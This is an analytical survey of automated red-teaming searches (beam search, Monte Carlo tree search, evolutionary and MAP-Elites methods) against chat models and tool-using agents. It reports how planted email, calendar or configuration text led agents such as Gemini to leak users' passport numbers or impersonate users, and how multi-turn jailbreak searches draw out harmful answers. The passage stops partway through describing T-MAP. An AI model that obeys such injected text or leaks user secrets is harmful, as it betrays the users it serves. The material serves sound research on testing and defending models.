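Some of the most detailed results on agents that use tools come from Google DeepMind. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini functions for reading and sending email and for reading and editing calendar events. The attacker plants text in an email or event, and succeeds if Gemini calls a function that passes on the user's passport number or another secret. Code checks that Gemini made the call and included the secret.

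Two of the attacks by Shi and colleagues are tree searches. Beam Search starts with a plain request for the secret, appends random tokens, and keeps the tokens that make the malicious call more probable, so it needs access to the target model's probabilities. The other is a version of TAP in which a language model writes the attacks in ordinary prose and is given only the agent's output. TAP's rating from 1 to 10 didn't help because Gemini either sent the secret or didn't, so Shi and colleagues ranked candidates by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn Gemini's response into the function call the attacker wanted.

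The planted text has to work without the attacker knowing the user's secret or earlier conversation, so they tested each candidate on 25 to 50 invented conversations. In the cost formula, that is $m$. At $m = 25$, the settings TAP used on chat models would allow up to 8,500 runs. The table gives success in stealing passport numbers on 500 conversations that the search had not used:

| Function and model | TAP | Random-token beam search |
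|---|---|---|
| Email, Gemini 2.0 | 99.8% | 74.8% |
| Email, Gemini 2.5 | 53.6% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Calendar, Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 0% |

TAP needed between 2,160 and 4,320 queries to find these attacks, while the random-token search, where it succeeded, needed between 12,519 and 125,188. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks developed from both methods. The training stopped nearly all the random strings but left much of the persuasive prose effective. Both methods keep a beam and prune it, so the difference in their results comes mostly from the text they generate and how they score it. A less capable agent can look safer than it is. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) attributes TAP's lower success against the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to that model's weaker abilities, not to real resistance.

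Shi and colleagues also tested Actor-Critic, a method close to linear refinement in which one model repeatedly revises the planted text using another model's feedback. Against Gemini 2.0, TAP had the higher success rate in 10 of 12 combinations of function, secret and text format. Branching may not explain all of TAP's advantage, because Actor-Critic's feedback was based on token probabilities, which predicted success poorly.

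Their simplest attack randomly dropped vowels and changed capitalization, keeping the best version so far. In 100 steps, its success rate on held-out conversations rose from 4% to 32%. TAP reached 99.8% in the comparable email test after trying roughly 54 to 108 candidates (2,700 queries at 25 to 50 per candidate). The two attacks tried a similar number of candidates, but a language model that rewrites the whole text has an obvious advantage over random character changes, with or without a tree. All these attacks also aim to trigger a single extra function call, and Shi and colleagues leave chains of several calls to future work.

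### How a beam loses good attacks

A beam can fill with near-duplicates. Revisions of a strong prompt tend to resemble it and score about as well, so after a few rounds every slot in the beam may hold a version of the same idea. If that idea fails, the search has no alternatives left to develop.

On reasoning problems, pruning has thrown away correct answers that plain sampling would have kept. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) studies language models that refine a whole answer in stages, while a second model scores the unfinished versions and the program prunes the weak ones. Eight candidates produced this way contained an average of 1.75 different answers per problem, compared with 4.31 for eight independent samples. At least one of the eight was correct on 67.3% of problems with pruning and on 81.05% without it.

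A beam can also prune a promising line before it starts to score well. In 46% of cases in the same experiments, keeping only the best-scoring candidate at the earliest recorded stage would have eliminated every line that later reached a correct answer. At the last stage the figure was 20%, and keeping four candidates there reduced it to 6%.

Pruning is especially likely to discard attacks that begin innocently. Suppose one conversation would earn scores of 0, 0 and 10 over three turns, and another 3, 3 and 3. After two turns, Tempest's running totals are 0 and 6, so the program deletes the first conversation, which would have succeeded on the next turn. Results with agents also vary by chance, so a beam search that tests each candidate once will sometimes drop a good attack after an unlucky run.

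One remedy is to run several beams that can't crowd each other out. Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, ran six TAP searches side by side against the chat model GPT-OSS 120B, each with its own persona and pair of attack strategies. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the attacks, success rose from 57.7% for ordinary TAP to 97.3%, and queries per goal rose from 56 to 90. Giving a single beam the strategy descriptions was enough to gain 34.7 of those 39.6 percentage points. The personas mainly increased the number of different successful prompts per goal. With a smaller attacking model, Granite 3.3 8B, six beams raised success by ten points but used 4.5 times as many queries. Morasso and colleagues suspect that the smaller model was producing redundant prompts.

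Another remedy is to keep older candidates instead of deleting them. *BeamAttack* lets the previous round's best candidates compete with the new ones. Best-first search stores every candidate it has tested and always expands the one with the highest score, wherever it is in the tree, so it can return to an attack it passed over ten rounds earlier. With 125 runs and five variations at a time, best-first search makes 25 expansions, which can form one line 25 levels deep or spread out near the start. A beam of width 5 would use 105 of those runs on five levels and wouldn't have enough left to complete a sixth. One misleadingly high score can keep best-first search in a single part of the tree, so practical versions usually choose the next candidate at random, with a bias towards high scores.

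### CONTRA: searching an agent's configuration

CONTRA searches for innocent-looking configuration files that lead an agent to take a harmful action. Nöther and colleagues took the 473 most downloaded skills from ClawHub, a public collection of add-ons for OpenClaw agents, and used a language model to generate two to five harmful actions for each. The search begins with a freshly installed agent. In each iteration, the program picks a stored configuration, and a model called the orchestrator proposes five changes to it, each to a single file. Smaller models write the new text. The agent then runs, and if there is a user task, a simulated user answers the agent's questions. The changes must not include a request for the harmful action or any form of manipulation. The search ends at the first success or after 25 iterations.

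The score $h$ of a failed configuration is the logarithm of the judge's probability of success, multiplied by the safety rating, in which 1 is severely unsafe and 5 is safe. Scores are therefore negative, and those closer to zero are more promising. The chance of picking configuration $i$ from an archive of $|A|$ configurations is

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda}{|A|} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\gamma(h_i - h_{\max})}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma(h_j - h_{\max})}}$$

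where $h_{\max}$ is the best score so far. The first term gives every configuration an equal share of $\lambda = 0.2$. The second divides the remaining 0.8 by score, and $\gamma = 0.4$ sets how strongly it favours the leaders. Take three configurations with scores of −2, −6 and −12. Their exponentials are 1, 0.202 and 0.018, which sum to 1.220. The leader's chance is $0.2/3 + 0.8 \times 1/1.220$, or about 0.72:

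| Judge's probability of success | Safety rating | Score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 2 | −2 | 0.72 |
| 14% | 3 | −6 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 4 | −12 | 0.08 |

The preference for high-scoring configurations weakens as the archive grows. If one configuration scores −2 and a hundred others score −12, the leader's chance of being selected falls to about 0.28, because the hundred small weights together exceed its own. Late in a search, CONTRA may therefore use most of its runs on poor candidates.

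CONTRA's successes, on 39.2% of the target actions, came after eight iterations on average, and 75.1% of the skills had at least one. Changing a single file was enough for only 8.3% of actions. Most of the increase came with the second and third changed files, and no success needed more than five. The most productive file was the Heartbeat file, a list of jobs that the agent does at regular intervals without being asked: 68.7% of successful attacks changed it. In that mode the agent seldom contacted the user for confirmation. A separate judge classed 91.8% of the successful configurations as benign. (A run counted as a success only if its safety rating was 3 or lower, because the judge otherwise included actions that the user had approved.)

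The agent in these tests ran on Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model. On a smaller set of 77 actions, rates for four other open models ranged from 32.5% to 75.3%, so the weakness isn't limited to Gemma.

None of this shows that the tree search was responsible for CONTRA's success rate. On 309 of the actions, Nöther and colleagues compared CONTRA (38.2%) with direct requests for the harmful action (1.3%) and injections planted in tool outputs (7.8%). CONTRA could try up to 125 configurations per action, but they describe no search over the wording of the requests or injections. They also compared it with two security scanners, but those look for malicious content in the skill file itself, which is a different problem. The paper does not include the necessary control, in which the same orchestrator writes 125 configurations from scratch and the agent runs on each. If every action were equally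 hard, this generator would need to succeed only once in about 250 attempts to match the 39.2%. Actions differ in difficulty, so the required success rate is higher, but nobody has measured by how much.

The 8.3% for single-file changes can't substitute for this control, because CONTRA used only some of its runs for them and would probably have found more successes if it had used all 125 for single-file changes. Each step changes one file, so every multi-file success built on an earlier configuration. But the orchestrator could have rewritten three files at once without a tree.

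Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the paper's case studies, and the researchers checked them. In one, an agent with access to the messaging service Slack impersonated its user by the second iteration with no change to its configuration, so the tree contributed nothing. In another, the search failed to elicit two harmful calendar actions in 25 iterations, but it never modified the Heartbeat file in any of those runs. Storing every configuration doesn't help if the orchestrator fails to propose the change that matters. Each skill took about eight GPU-hours to test, so running the missing control on the 25 skills used to compare models would take around 200.

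## Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps every branch and uses the results so far to choose which one to run next, whereas beam search drops candidates without exploring where they might have led. Programs that play Go made the method famous. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published its usual form, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), in 2006.

Each round has four steps. In selection, the program starts at the root and moves down the tree, using a formula to choose a child at each node, until it reaches a node with room for another child. In expansion, it adds that child. In simulation, also called a rollout, it plays on from the new child for a few moves, or to the end, to get a result. In backpropagation, it goes back up the path and, at each node, adds one to the visit count and the result to the node's total.

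Suppose each node is a conversation with a chat model, and the judge gives a harmless opening question a score of 0. The simulation continues for three more turns and ends in a reply that scores 0.8. Backpropagation credits the opening with 0.8, so the search will tend to return to it. Tempest's beam search could have discarded the same opening after one turn because of its score of 0.

### Choosing the next branch

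The selection formula adds a bonus for uncertainty to each child's average reward:

$$\mathrm{UCT}(i) = \frac{Q_i}{N_i} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_i}}$$

Here $Q_i$ is the total reward of child $i$, $N_i$ its number of visits, $N$ the number of visits to its parent, and $c$ the exploration constant. The bonus is large for a child with few visits and shrinks each time the search goes there. Take a parent with 20 visits and three children:

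| Child | Visits | Mean reward | Score with $c = 1$ | Score with $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Second | 6 | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 1.22 | 0.61 |

With $c = 1$, the search picks the third child, even though it has never succeeded. This is reasonable because a branch with a true success rate of 30% fails twice in a row 49% of the time. If the third child fails again, its score drops to 1.01 and the search tries the second child next. With $c = 0.5$, the search goes back to the first child.

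Some papers put $2\ln N$ under the square root instead of $\ln N$. That raises the bonus by 41%, and the search then selects the third child even with $c = 0.5$. Exploration constants from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Under UCT, a child with no visits has an infinite bonus, so the search must try every child once before it can return to any of them. PUCT, a variant that the Go program AlphaGo made well known, avoids this by using a prior $P_i$, which is a guess at how promising a child is before the search has tested it:

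$$\mathrm{PUCT}(i) = \frac{Q_i}{N_i} + c\,P_i\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N_i}$$

In the example with $c = 1$ and a prior of one third for each child, the scores are 0.61, 0.55 and 0.50, so the search selects the first child. If the prior is 0.6 for the third child and 0.2 for each of the others, the search selects the third, which scores 0.89. A good prior saves many runs, but a bad one can keep the search away from a branch until the budget runs out.

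### Looking for likely plane collisions

Engineers used Monte Carlo tree search to test aircraft safety equipment before anyone used it on language models. In 2015, Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when there is a risk of collision. Their method, which they called adaptive stress testing, searched simulated encounters for near mid-air collisions, meaning two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

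A collision avoidance system fails so rarely that random simulation seldom shows a failure. A search that only wants collisions has the opposite problem, because it can find absurd ones that no real flight would produce. Lee and colleagues therefore rewarded the search for making the failure likely as well as for reaching it:

$$R = \sum_{t} \log p(x_t) + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the aircraft nearly collide}\\ -d & \text{if they do not}\end{cases}$$

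Here, $x_t$ stands for the random events at step $t$, such as the pilots' steering; $R_E$ is a bonus for reaching a failure; and $d$ is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The sum of the log probabilities is the log of their product, so among paths that end in a near collision, the most probable gets the highest reward. The search found more near collisions than random simulation did, and the ones it found were more likely.

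The aircraft problem suits tree search unusually well because the miss distance shows whether a failed attempt came close, and because the engineers could return the simulator to an earlier position. The search could not see the simulator's internal state, but the engineers controlled its random seeds, and replaying the same seeds reproduced the same position exactly. Commercial language models rarely allow exact replay.

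Most attackers of language models also do not account for how likely a failure is in normal use. Kov (Moss, 2024), which uses Monte Carlo tree search to find harmful behaviour in closed chat models, comes closer to doing so. It optimises strings of tokens to append to a request, using open models whose internals it can read. Its objective includes a term for log-perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. This term pushes the search towards natural wording, although users might still not send the resulting text.

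### AgentVigil: a bandit with a family tree

AgentVigil attacks agents that use tools. Wang and colleagues start with injection templates taken from earlier research, online sources and their own ideas. Each template has blanks for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal. In each round, the program selects a template, and a language model rewords it or blends two templates. The program then plants the new version in a sample of test cases and runs the agent on each.

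Each run gives only a yes or a no, but a template tested on many tasks can still earn a graded score. If it succeeds on $s$ of $n$ tasks, and $u$ of those successes are on tasks that no earlier template had broken, its score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{n} + C\,\frac{u}{n}$$

Suppose $C = 1$ and $n = 35$. A template that breaks 14 tasks, four of them for the first time, scores 0.51. Another that breaks 16 tasks, all of which earlier templates had already broken, scores 0.46. The bonus thus makes the search more likely to keep templates that break new tasks.

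AgentVigil chooses which template to reword next by adding an exploration bonus to this score, much as UCT does. But it compares all stored templates at once instead of moving down the tree, and it runs no simulated continuations. After testing a new template, it adds a visit to each of the template's ancestors, which lowers their exploration bonus. It doesn't pass the new template's score up to them, so a template's score doesn't rise when its descendants do well.

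AgentVigil's search lacks most of the planning in Monte Carlo tree search, because planting a text is a single action with no second move to simulate. The task is closer to a bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The machines here correspond to candidate texts. AgentVigil also tracks which text descends from which, but this ancestry affects only the visit counts.

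Wang and colleagues split AgentDojo's combinations of user task and attacker goal into 142 for the search and 173 for a later test. They ran the search for ten rounds, generating three new templates per round, against an agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini. They tested each template on a random quarter of the tasks. If that means a quarter of the 142 combinations, each template required about 35 runs of the target agent, and the 30 new templates required a little over 1,000 in total, not counting tests of the starting collection.

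AgentDojo's handcrafted attacks succeeded on 38% of the search tasks. AgentVigil's starting templates succeeded on 63% before any search, and the search raised this to 71%. About three quarters of the improvement over the handcrafted attacks therefore came from better starting templates. The search added the remaining eight percentage points, or about 11 tasks.

These rates also count a task as broken if any one of several prompts succeeds on it. For the later tests, Wang and colleagues used the five highest-scoring prompts, so 71% is not the success rate of a single planted email. Five prompts that each worked on 22% of tasks would together reach 71% if their successes were independent. In practice their successes overlap, so the individual prompts probably worked on more than 22% of tasks. The combined rate can also only rise as the search tries more templates, so 30 extra templates chosen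 without any skill would have added something too.

Wang and colleagues tested a version that chose templates at random. It improved markedly more slowly, which suggests that feedback helps. But that version lacked both the scoring and the selection formula, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A greedy program that always reworded the highest-scoring template might have done just as well. The exploration bonus had little chance to affect the results, because the search made only a few dozen selections from a pool that grew by 30 templates, choosing each template about once at most on average.

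The prompts worked well on new tasks but unevenly on other models. These are the success rates on the 173 tasks that the search had not used:

| Model behind the agent | Handcrafted attacks | AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (used in the search) | 34% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the optimised prompts did worse than the handcrafted ones, and the gap was wider on the search tasks (3% against 12%). Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude is more vulnerable to simpler prompts. The search keeps prompts that work on the model it attacks, and on o3-mini those seem to have been more elaborate. The optimised prompts also proved specialised when the researchers added a defence that repeats the user's instructions after every tool call. AgentVigil's success rate on o3-mini fell from 71% to 12%, below the 21% of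 the handcrafted attacks. The search had not been run against that defence, so the 12% doesn't show what an attacker who adapted to it could achieve.

AgentVigil also attacked web agents on the VWA-Adv benchmark, with GPT-4o as the target and ten new templates in each of ten rounds. The handcrafted attacks succeeded on 36% of tasks and the starting templates on 54%. The paper gives the final rate as 70% in its text and 60% in its results table, so the search may have added 16 percentage points or only six. In another test, on a local copy of a shopping site, a planted customer review sent an agent to an attacker-chosen URL during a task of more than ten steps.

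### Trees of conversations

Monte Carlo tree search can plan an attack over several turns when the attacker can respond to each reply. The methods that do this attack chat models. *DAMON* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) treats every turn as a move in a game and searches for sequences of smaller requests that together draw out a harmful answer. The paper tests this method on five language models with three safety datasets.

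*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar search in more detail. Each node is a conversation, and each branch is one of three kinds of move: bringing in related topics, splitting the request into parts, or recasting it in a plausible setting such as professional research. A language model writes a message that carries out the move, and the target replies. The program then asks the target the original harmful question, with the conversation so far as context. The reward is 1 if GPT-4o judges the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise. Each conversation has at most five turns.

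On HarmBench, MUSE succeeded on 24% of requests against GPT-4o, 78.5% against Qwen2.5-7B and 6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its average over five chat models was 37.8%, compared with 20.9% for ActorAttack, the better of two rival multi-turn methods. But the rival methods used GPT-4o to write their attacks, while MUSE used an open model with 30 billion parameters and no safety training. The choice of attacking model affects the success rate. When Yan and colleagues replaced theirs with a model of 7 billion parameters, success against Llama-3-8B on another benchmark, JailbreakBench, fell from 22.2% to 15.4%.

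Removing each kind of move in turn lowered success against Llama-3-8B on HarmBench from 35.8% to about 30%. No experiment removed the tree search, which may have contributed little to the success rate. Until the first success, every reward is 0, so the first term of the UCT formula is 0 for every child and the search selects the children with the fewest visits. This usefully spreads attempts evenly over the available moves, but a simpler program could do the same by counting how often it has tried each move.

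The number of model calls supports the same conclusion. MUSE used an average of 5.2 calls per successful attack on Llama-3-70B, 6.0 on Qwen2.5-7B and 7.5 on GPT-4o. Each turn requires two replies from the target, one to the attacker's message and one to the harmful question, so a full five-turn conversation takes ten calls. Unless these averages leave out failed conversations, the average success on those three models came during the first conversation, before there were any results to backpropagate. Only Claude clearly needed several conversations, with an average of 26.1 calls per success.

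The statistics become more informative once some conversations have succeeded. Yan and colleagues use the share of successes below each node to find turns that look innocent but often lead to harm, then train the target to respond more safely at those turns.

*LLaVAShield* uses graded rewards, so failed attacks can still guide its search. The search generates unsafe conversations for training the paper's main subject, a content filter for chat models that accept images. After each turn, GPT-4o scores the target's replies so far from 1 to 5 for harm and for progress towards the attacker's goal. GPT-4o doesn't receive the attacker's messages, so an alarming question can't raise the score by itself. The program simulates one more turn, rescales the resulting score $s$ to $(s-1)/4$, and passes it up the tree.

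For a child $u$ of node $v$, the selection rule is

$$(1-\beta)\frac{Q_u}{N_u} + \beta\,\hat{B}_u + a\,P_u\,\frac{\sqrt{N_v}}{1+N_u}$$

where $\hat{B}_u$ is the best score found anywhere below $u$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how much that best score counts. This suits an attacker, who needs one path that works and doesn't care about the average. Suppose one branch has earned 0.5 on all of its four visits, and another has earned 0.1 three times and 0.9 once. The averages, 0.5 and 0.3, favour the first. With $\beta = 0.5$, the first two terms sum to 0.5 for the first branch and 0.6 for the second.

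The prior $P_u$ is less well suited to the task because it is the judge's score for the child itself. The search therefore gives its exploration bonus mainly to conversations that already look harmful. If the program rescales this score in the same way as the reward, a child that scores 1 gets no exploration bonus, even if the search has rarely visited it. The search can then return to that child only because of what its simulations find, and those simulations look just one turn ahead.

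With at most 30 iterations, two children per node and ten turns per conversation, the search succeeded on 98% of goals against GPT-4o, 90% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 52% against GPT-5-mini. Each iteration uses up to two turns, and the attacker may rewrite a refused message up to three times. An unsuccessful search can therefore send up to 60 messages if the target never refuses and up to 240 if it always refuses.

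*LLaVAShield* also compares the tree with a single line of conversation on 60 goals, using GPT-4o as the target. The tree produced 46 conversations with the top score of 5 and averaged 4.62, while the single line produced 28 and averaged 3.22. This is one of the few direct comparisons, but the paper does not report how many attempts the single line had. If it had only one conversation per goal, it succeeded 47% of the time. Three independent conversations could then have succeeded on up to 85% of goals, so a few restarts could plausibly have matched the tree. GPT-4o judged both the search and the final results, so there was no held-out judge.

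### Trees of prompts

Other methods called Monte Carlo tree search build trees in which each node holds a single prompt derived from its parent, as AgentVigil does. *RedHit* (Sorkhpour, Yazdinejad and Dehghantanha, 2025) stores a prompt, the language model's response and a reward at each node. The reward comes from several detectors in Garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, so it gives finer feedback than a single yes-or-no verdict. It also uses the results of earlier rounds to train the model that writes the prompts.

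*Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents its attack on chat models as planning with a world model. A world model normally predicts how the environment will respond, so that a program can evaluate moves before making them. Here, the language model in that role (Mistral-7B) writes the next prompt, following an instruction to be, for example, both concise and ambiguous. The program then scores the prompt without simulating anything further. Chen and colleagues trained the model to follow such instructions closely and to vary its output, so it is better described as a trained generator of attacks.

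The reward is at least 1 for a success, with more for severe violations, and −1 for a failure. The search adds 0.1 for a node it has not visited before and a bonus if the prompt and response are similar in meaning, and it typically subtracts 0.1 for each level of depth. Since every failure gets the same −1, only these smaller terms distinguish one failed prompt from another. They favour prompts near the root and responses that stay on topic, which may include refusals.

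On HarmBench, the method succeeded against the chat model Vicuna-7B on 90.0% of requests, using 14.1 queries on average. TAP succeeded on 67.5% with 16.8 queries, and AutoDAN, another attack, succeeded on 89.4%. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the method and TAP had similar success rates (45.1% and 45.6%, respectively).

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system and attacked Vicuna-7B with the rest:

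| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.0% | 14.1 |
| No training of the generator | 51.8% | 25.4 |
| No reward | 10.0% | 45.4 |
| No tree search | 0% | – |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the last row that the tree search is essential. But in the same paper, sending Vicuna-7B the harmful requests with no attack succeeded 20.0% of the time. A version that does worse than this has probably stopped working as an attacker, and they themselves call the result a complete failure of the system. That result can't show how well the trained generator would do if it wrote 14 or 50 prompts independently. The 38-point drop without training is more informative and suggests that much of the method's success comes from the model that writes the prompts.

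### Where the method strains

Monte Carlo tree search works best when each simulation takes little computation. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program, ran 1,600 simulations for every move, and a computer can easily simulate Go from its rules. Nobody has such rules for a language model, so the attacker has to query the target to find out how a conversation might continue. A simulated turn therefore takes as much computation as a real one. If the target is an agent, the attacker may also have to run the tools and restore the environment afterwards.

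Small budgets leave few visits for each node. Suppose an attacker has 125 target runs, as CONTRA does, and five children per node. If the search spreads its visits evenly, each child of the root gets 25 visits, each grandchild five, and each node on the third level one. Most deeper nodes get none. The formula concentrates visits on promising branches, but identifying those branches requires reliable averages.

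Random behaviour in the target makes those averages harder to estimate. An attacker needs about 46 runs of each branch to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, one that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time. MUSE and *LLaVAShield* reduce the problem by setting the target's temperature to 0, which makes its replies nearly deterministic. The search then learns faster, but it may find a conversation that works only at that setting. AgentVigil tests each template on many tasks, which gives a steadier score but is also why 30 templates take so many runs.

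Language also offers far more moves than a board game. Even ten possible messages per turn give 100,000 five-turn conversations, and a search that had to try every possible message before revisiting one would never revisit any. *LLaVAShield* allows only two children per node, which keeps the tree manageable but leaves the search no good way to continue from a node if both children are poor.

A more flexible remedy, progressive widening, lets a node have more children as it gains visits:

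$$\text{number of children} \le k\,N^{\alpha}$$

With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a node may have its second child after four visits and its tenth after 100. The search visits promising conversations more often, so they get more alternatives than poor ones. But an attacker with 125 runs could try at most 11 opening messages. Whether any of them is good depends on the language model that writes them.

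## Evolutionary search and archives of diverse attacks

Evolutionary search keeps a population of attacks and creates new ones from those that have done well. Using terms from biology, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, call a candidate's score its fitness, a random change to one candidate a mutation, and a mixture of parts from two parents a crossover. Selection means choosing which candidates become parents, usually favouring the fitter ones, and replacement means choosing which candidates to remove to make room for their children.

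Genetic search and beam search both keep several candidates, but beam search develops each one separately. Genetic search can use crossover to combine effective parts of two attacks, and it usually gives weaker candidates some chance of becoming parents.

Random changes to letters or words soon turn prose into gibberish, so most evolutionary attacks on language models use another language model to mutate the prompts. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) uses AutoDAN, an attack on chat models, as its worked example. AutoDAN starts with a set of known jailbreak prompts, tests them on the target, combines parts of the better ones at several levels of the text's structure, and has a language model reword the results.

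Some attackers of tool-using agents leave even more to the language model. *AutoDojo* (2026) gives a model a leaderboard of earlier injections with their success rates and asks it to revise or combine them. A separate rule forces a change of strategy when scores stop improving. *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper about a defence, uses a more conventional attacker with two "islands", populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Its population limit of 200 matches its budget of 200 evaluations per test case, so it never discards an attack for lack of room. Nasr and colleagues tried both islands and a single database, and doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm has much effect.

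### How a population collapses

Selection can fill a population with the descendants of one prompt. Suppose the members of one family are $s$ times as likely to become parents as all the others, their children inherit the advantage, and each generation replaces the last. If $x_t$ is the family's expected share of the population after $t$ generations, then

$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t} = s^t\,\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}$$

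A single prompt makes up 2% of a population of 50. If it and its descendants are twice as likely to reproduce as the other prompts, they make up about 57% of the population after six generations and 95% after ten.

One remedy is speciation, in which the program groups similar prompts into species and considers the groups when choosing parents. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared ways of forming the groups. The target, the chat model Llama 3.1 8B, also wrote the prompts. OpenAI's moderation service scored each reply from 0 to 1 for illicit content. Each configuration had ten runs, and every run started with the same 50 prompts and tested 2,000.

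They measured similarity either with embeddings, which place texts of similar meaning close together, or with a model that estimates whether one prompt logically implies the other. They then grouped the prompts into species, either around a leader (the best prompt in the group) or by linking neighbours into chains.

| How the species form | Median number of species | Median score of the top 50 prompts |
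|---|---|---|
| No species | – | 0.60 |
| Embeddings, leaders | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, leaders | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication, chains | 2 | 0.80 |

When prompts were grouped using implication and chains, the largest species typically held 99.5% of all grouped prompts, and four of the ten runs ended with one species. The grouping method causes part of this collapse, because a chain can put two unrelated prompts in the same species if each resembles a prompt in between. In a trial on 3,139 stored prompts, 81% of the members of such species were off-topic.

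The prompts' origins are better evidence that the search had narrowed. Of this configuration's prompts that scored above 0.9, 70 belonged to no species, and Shelar and Desell traced 34 of those 70 to a single starting prompt. With embeddings and chains, the 21 species whose best prompt scored above 0.9 covered 20 different topics.

Both configurations reached the same top score, so comparing top scores alone would have missed the difference. The top 50 prompts also became more alike over time in every configuration. Chains scored higher than leaders, but the uncertainty intervals for the difference included zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that either method finds stronger attacks.

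### One winner per cell

Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites algorithm protects diversity more directly. The user chooses a few traits and divides the range of each into intervals, which produces a grid. Each cell stores an elite, the best candidate found so far with that combination of traits. For robots, the grid might hold the fastest design for each combination of height and weight.

The program places some random candidates in the grid. It then repeatedly picks an elite at random, modifies it, measures the child's fitness and traits, and puts the child in the matching cell if that cell is empty or its occupant is less fit. A child competes only with the occupant of its own cell, so one strong family of candidates can't displace all the other kinds.

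Keeping weak elites can also help the search find strong ones. A small change to a modest solution in one cell may produce an excellent solution in another, which a search confined to the second cell would never have found. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions in each cell than separate searches did.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied the algorithm to chat models. Its grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play. The program picks a stored prompt and a destination cell, and Llama 2 70B rewrites the prompt to suit that cell's category and style. A judge compares the target's answer with the one that the cell's current elite produced, and the cell then stores whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because a judge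 can't score any prompt higher than one that already has the maximum score.

After 2,000 rounds, or about 20 per cell, roughly 92% of the stored prompts drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% drew them from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4, which had not guided the search, judged the answers.

Samvelyan and colleagues also included two controls that most of the tree search papers lack. One generated every prompt from scratch and kept the best in each cell, which is repeated sampling. The other modified prompts only within their own cells, much like linear refinement. Rainbow Teaming beat both on Llama 2 7B. In a related task of finding trivia questions that the same model gets wrong, the full method reached an average fitness of 0.91 and filled 97% of the grid, compared with 0.79 and 90% for questions written from scratch. In chat, reusing earlier attacks across categories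 therefore improves on repeated sampling.

A grid does not guarantee variety, though. Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell before rewriting a prompt and doesn't check that the result belongs there, so nearly the same text can occupy many cells. To prevent this, the program rejects any rewritten prompt that is too similar to the one it came from, which removes about 24% of them. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive was less informative because the overlap in wording among stored prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 means identical.

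### Evolving plans for a conversation

*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to conversations with chat models. Each stored attack is a plan divided into phases, each with an aim and a turn limit. An attacking model improvises the wording. Crossover can combine whole phases from two plans, which keeps the result coherent.

The program creates 35% of new plans by revising an old one based on its failed conversation, 35% by varying an old plan freely, 20% by crossover and 10% from scratch. A plan's fitness depends on the share of its conversations that succeed and the most severe reply in any of them, so a plan that gets partial compliance before failing ranks above one that gets only refusals. Within each of six risk categories, the archive favours plans that differ from their nearest neighbours, so nobody has to list the attack styles in advance.

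EvoFlint succeeded on 35.8% of HarmBench requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59.7% against GPT-5.4, 94.3% against Qwen3-32B and 98.7% against GPT-4o. It averaged 72.1% across the four models, compared with 44.0% for X-Teaming, a multi-turn attacker that plans afresh for each request. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacks succeeded on 91% of cybercrime requests but on none of the chemical and biological requests.

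The two systems did not have equal budgets. EvoFlint's settings allow up to 1,350 conversations during the search (five generations, six categories, 15 plans and three trials each), and it can then try several stored plans on each request. Qiao and colleagues ran the other methods with their standard settings. They also didn't test EvoFlint with only its from-scratch operator, so how much evolution contributes is unknown.

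### T-MAP: learning from tool calls

*T-MAP* adapts the grid to agents that use tools. The attacker is a malicious user who submits a single prompt, and the agent then makes the tool calls. The grid has eight risk categories, including data leaks and property loss, and eight attack styles, including role play and false claims of authority. Each of the 64 cells stores a prompt and the full trajectory it produced.

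The search starts by writing and testing one seed prompt for each cell. It then repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a target cell at random and a parent cell from those whose prompts got past a refusal.
2. An analyst model reads the parent's trajectory to find what helped the attack, and the target cell's trajectory to find what went wrong.
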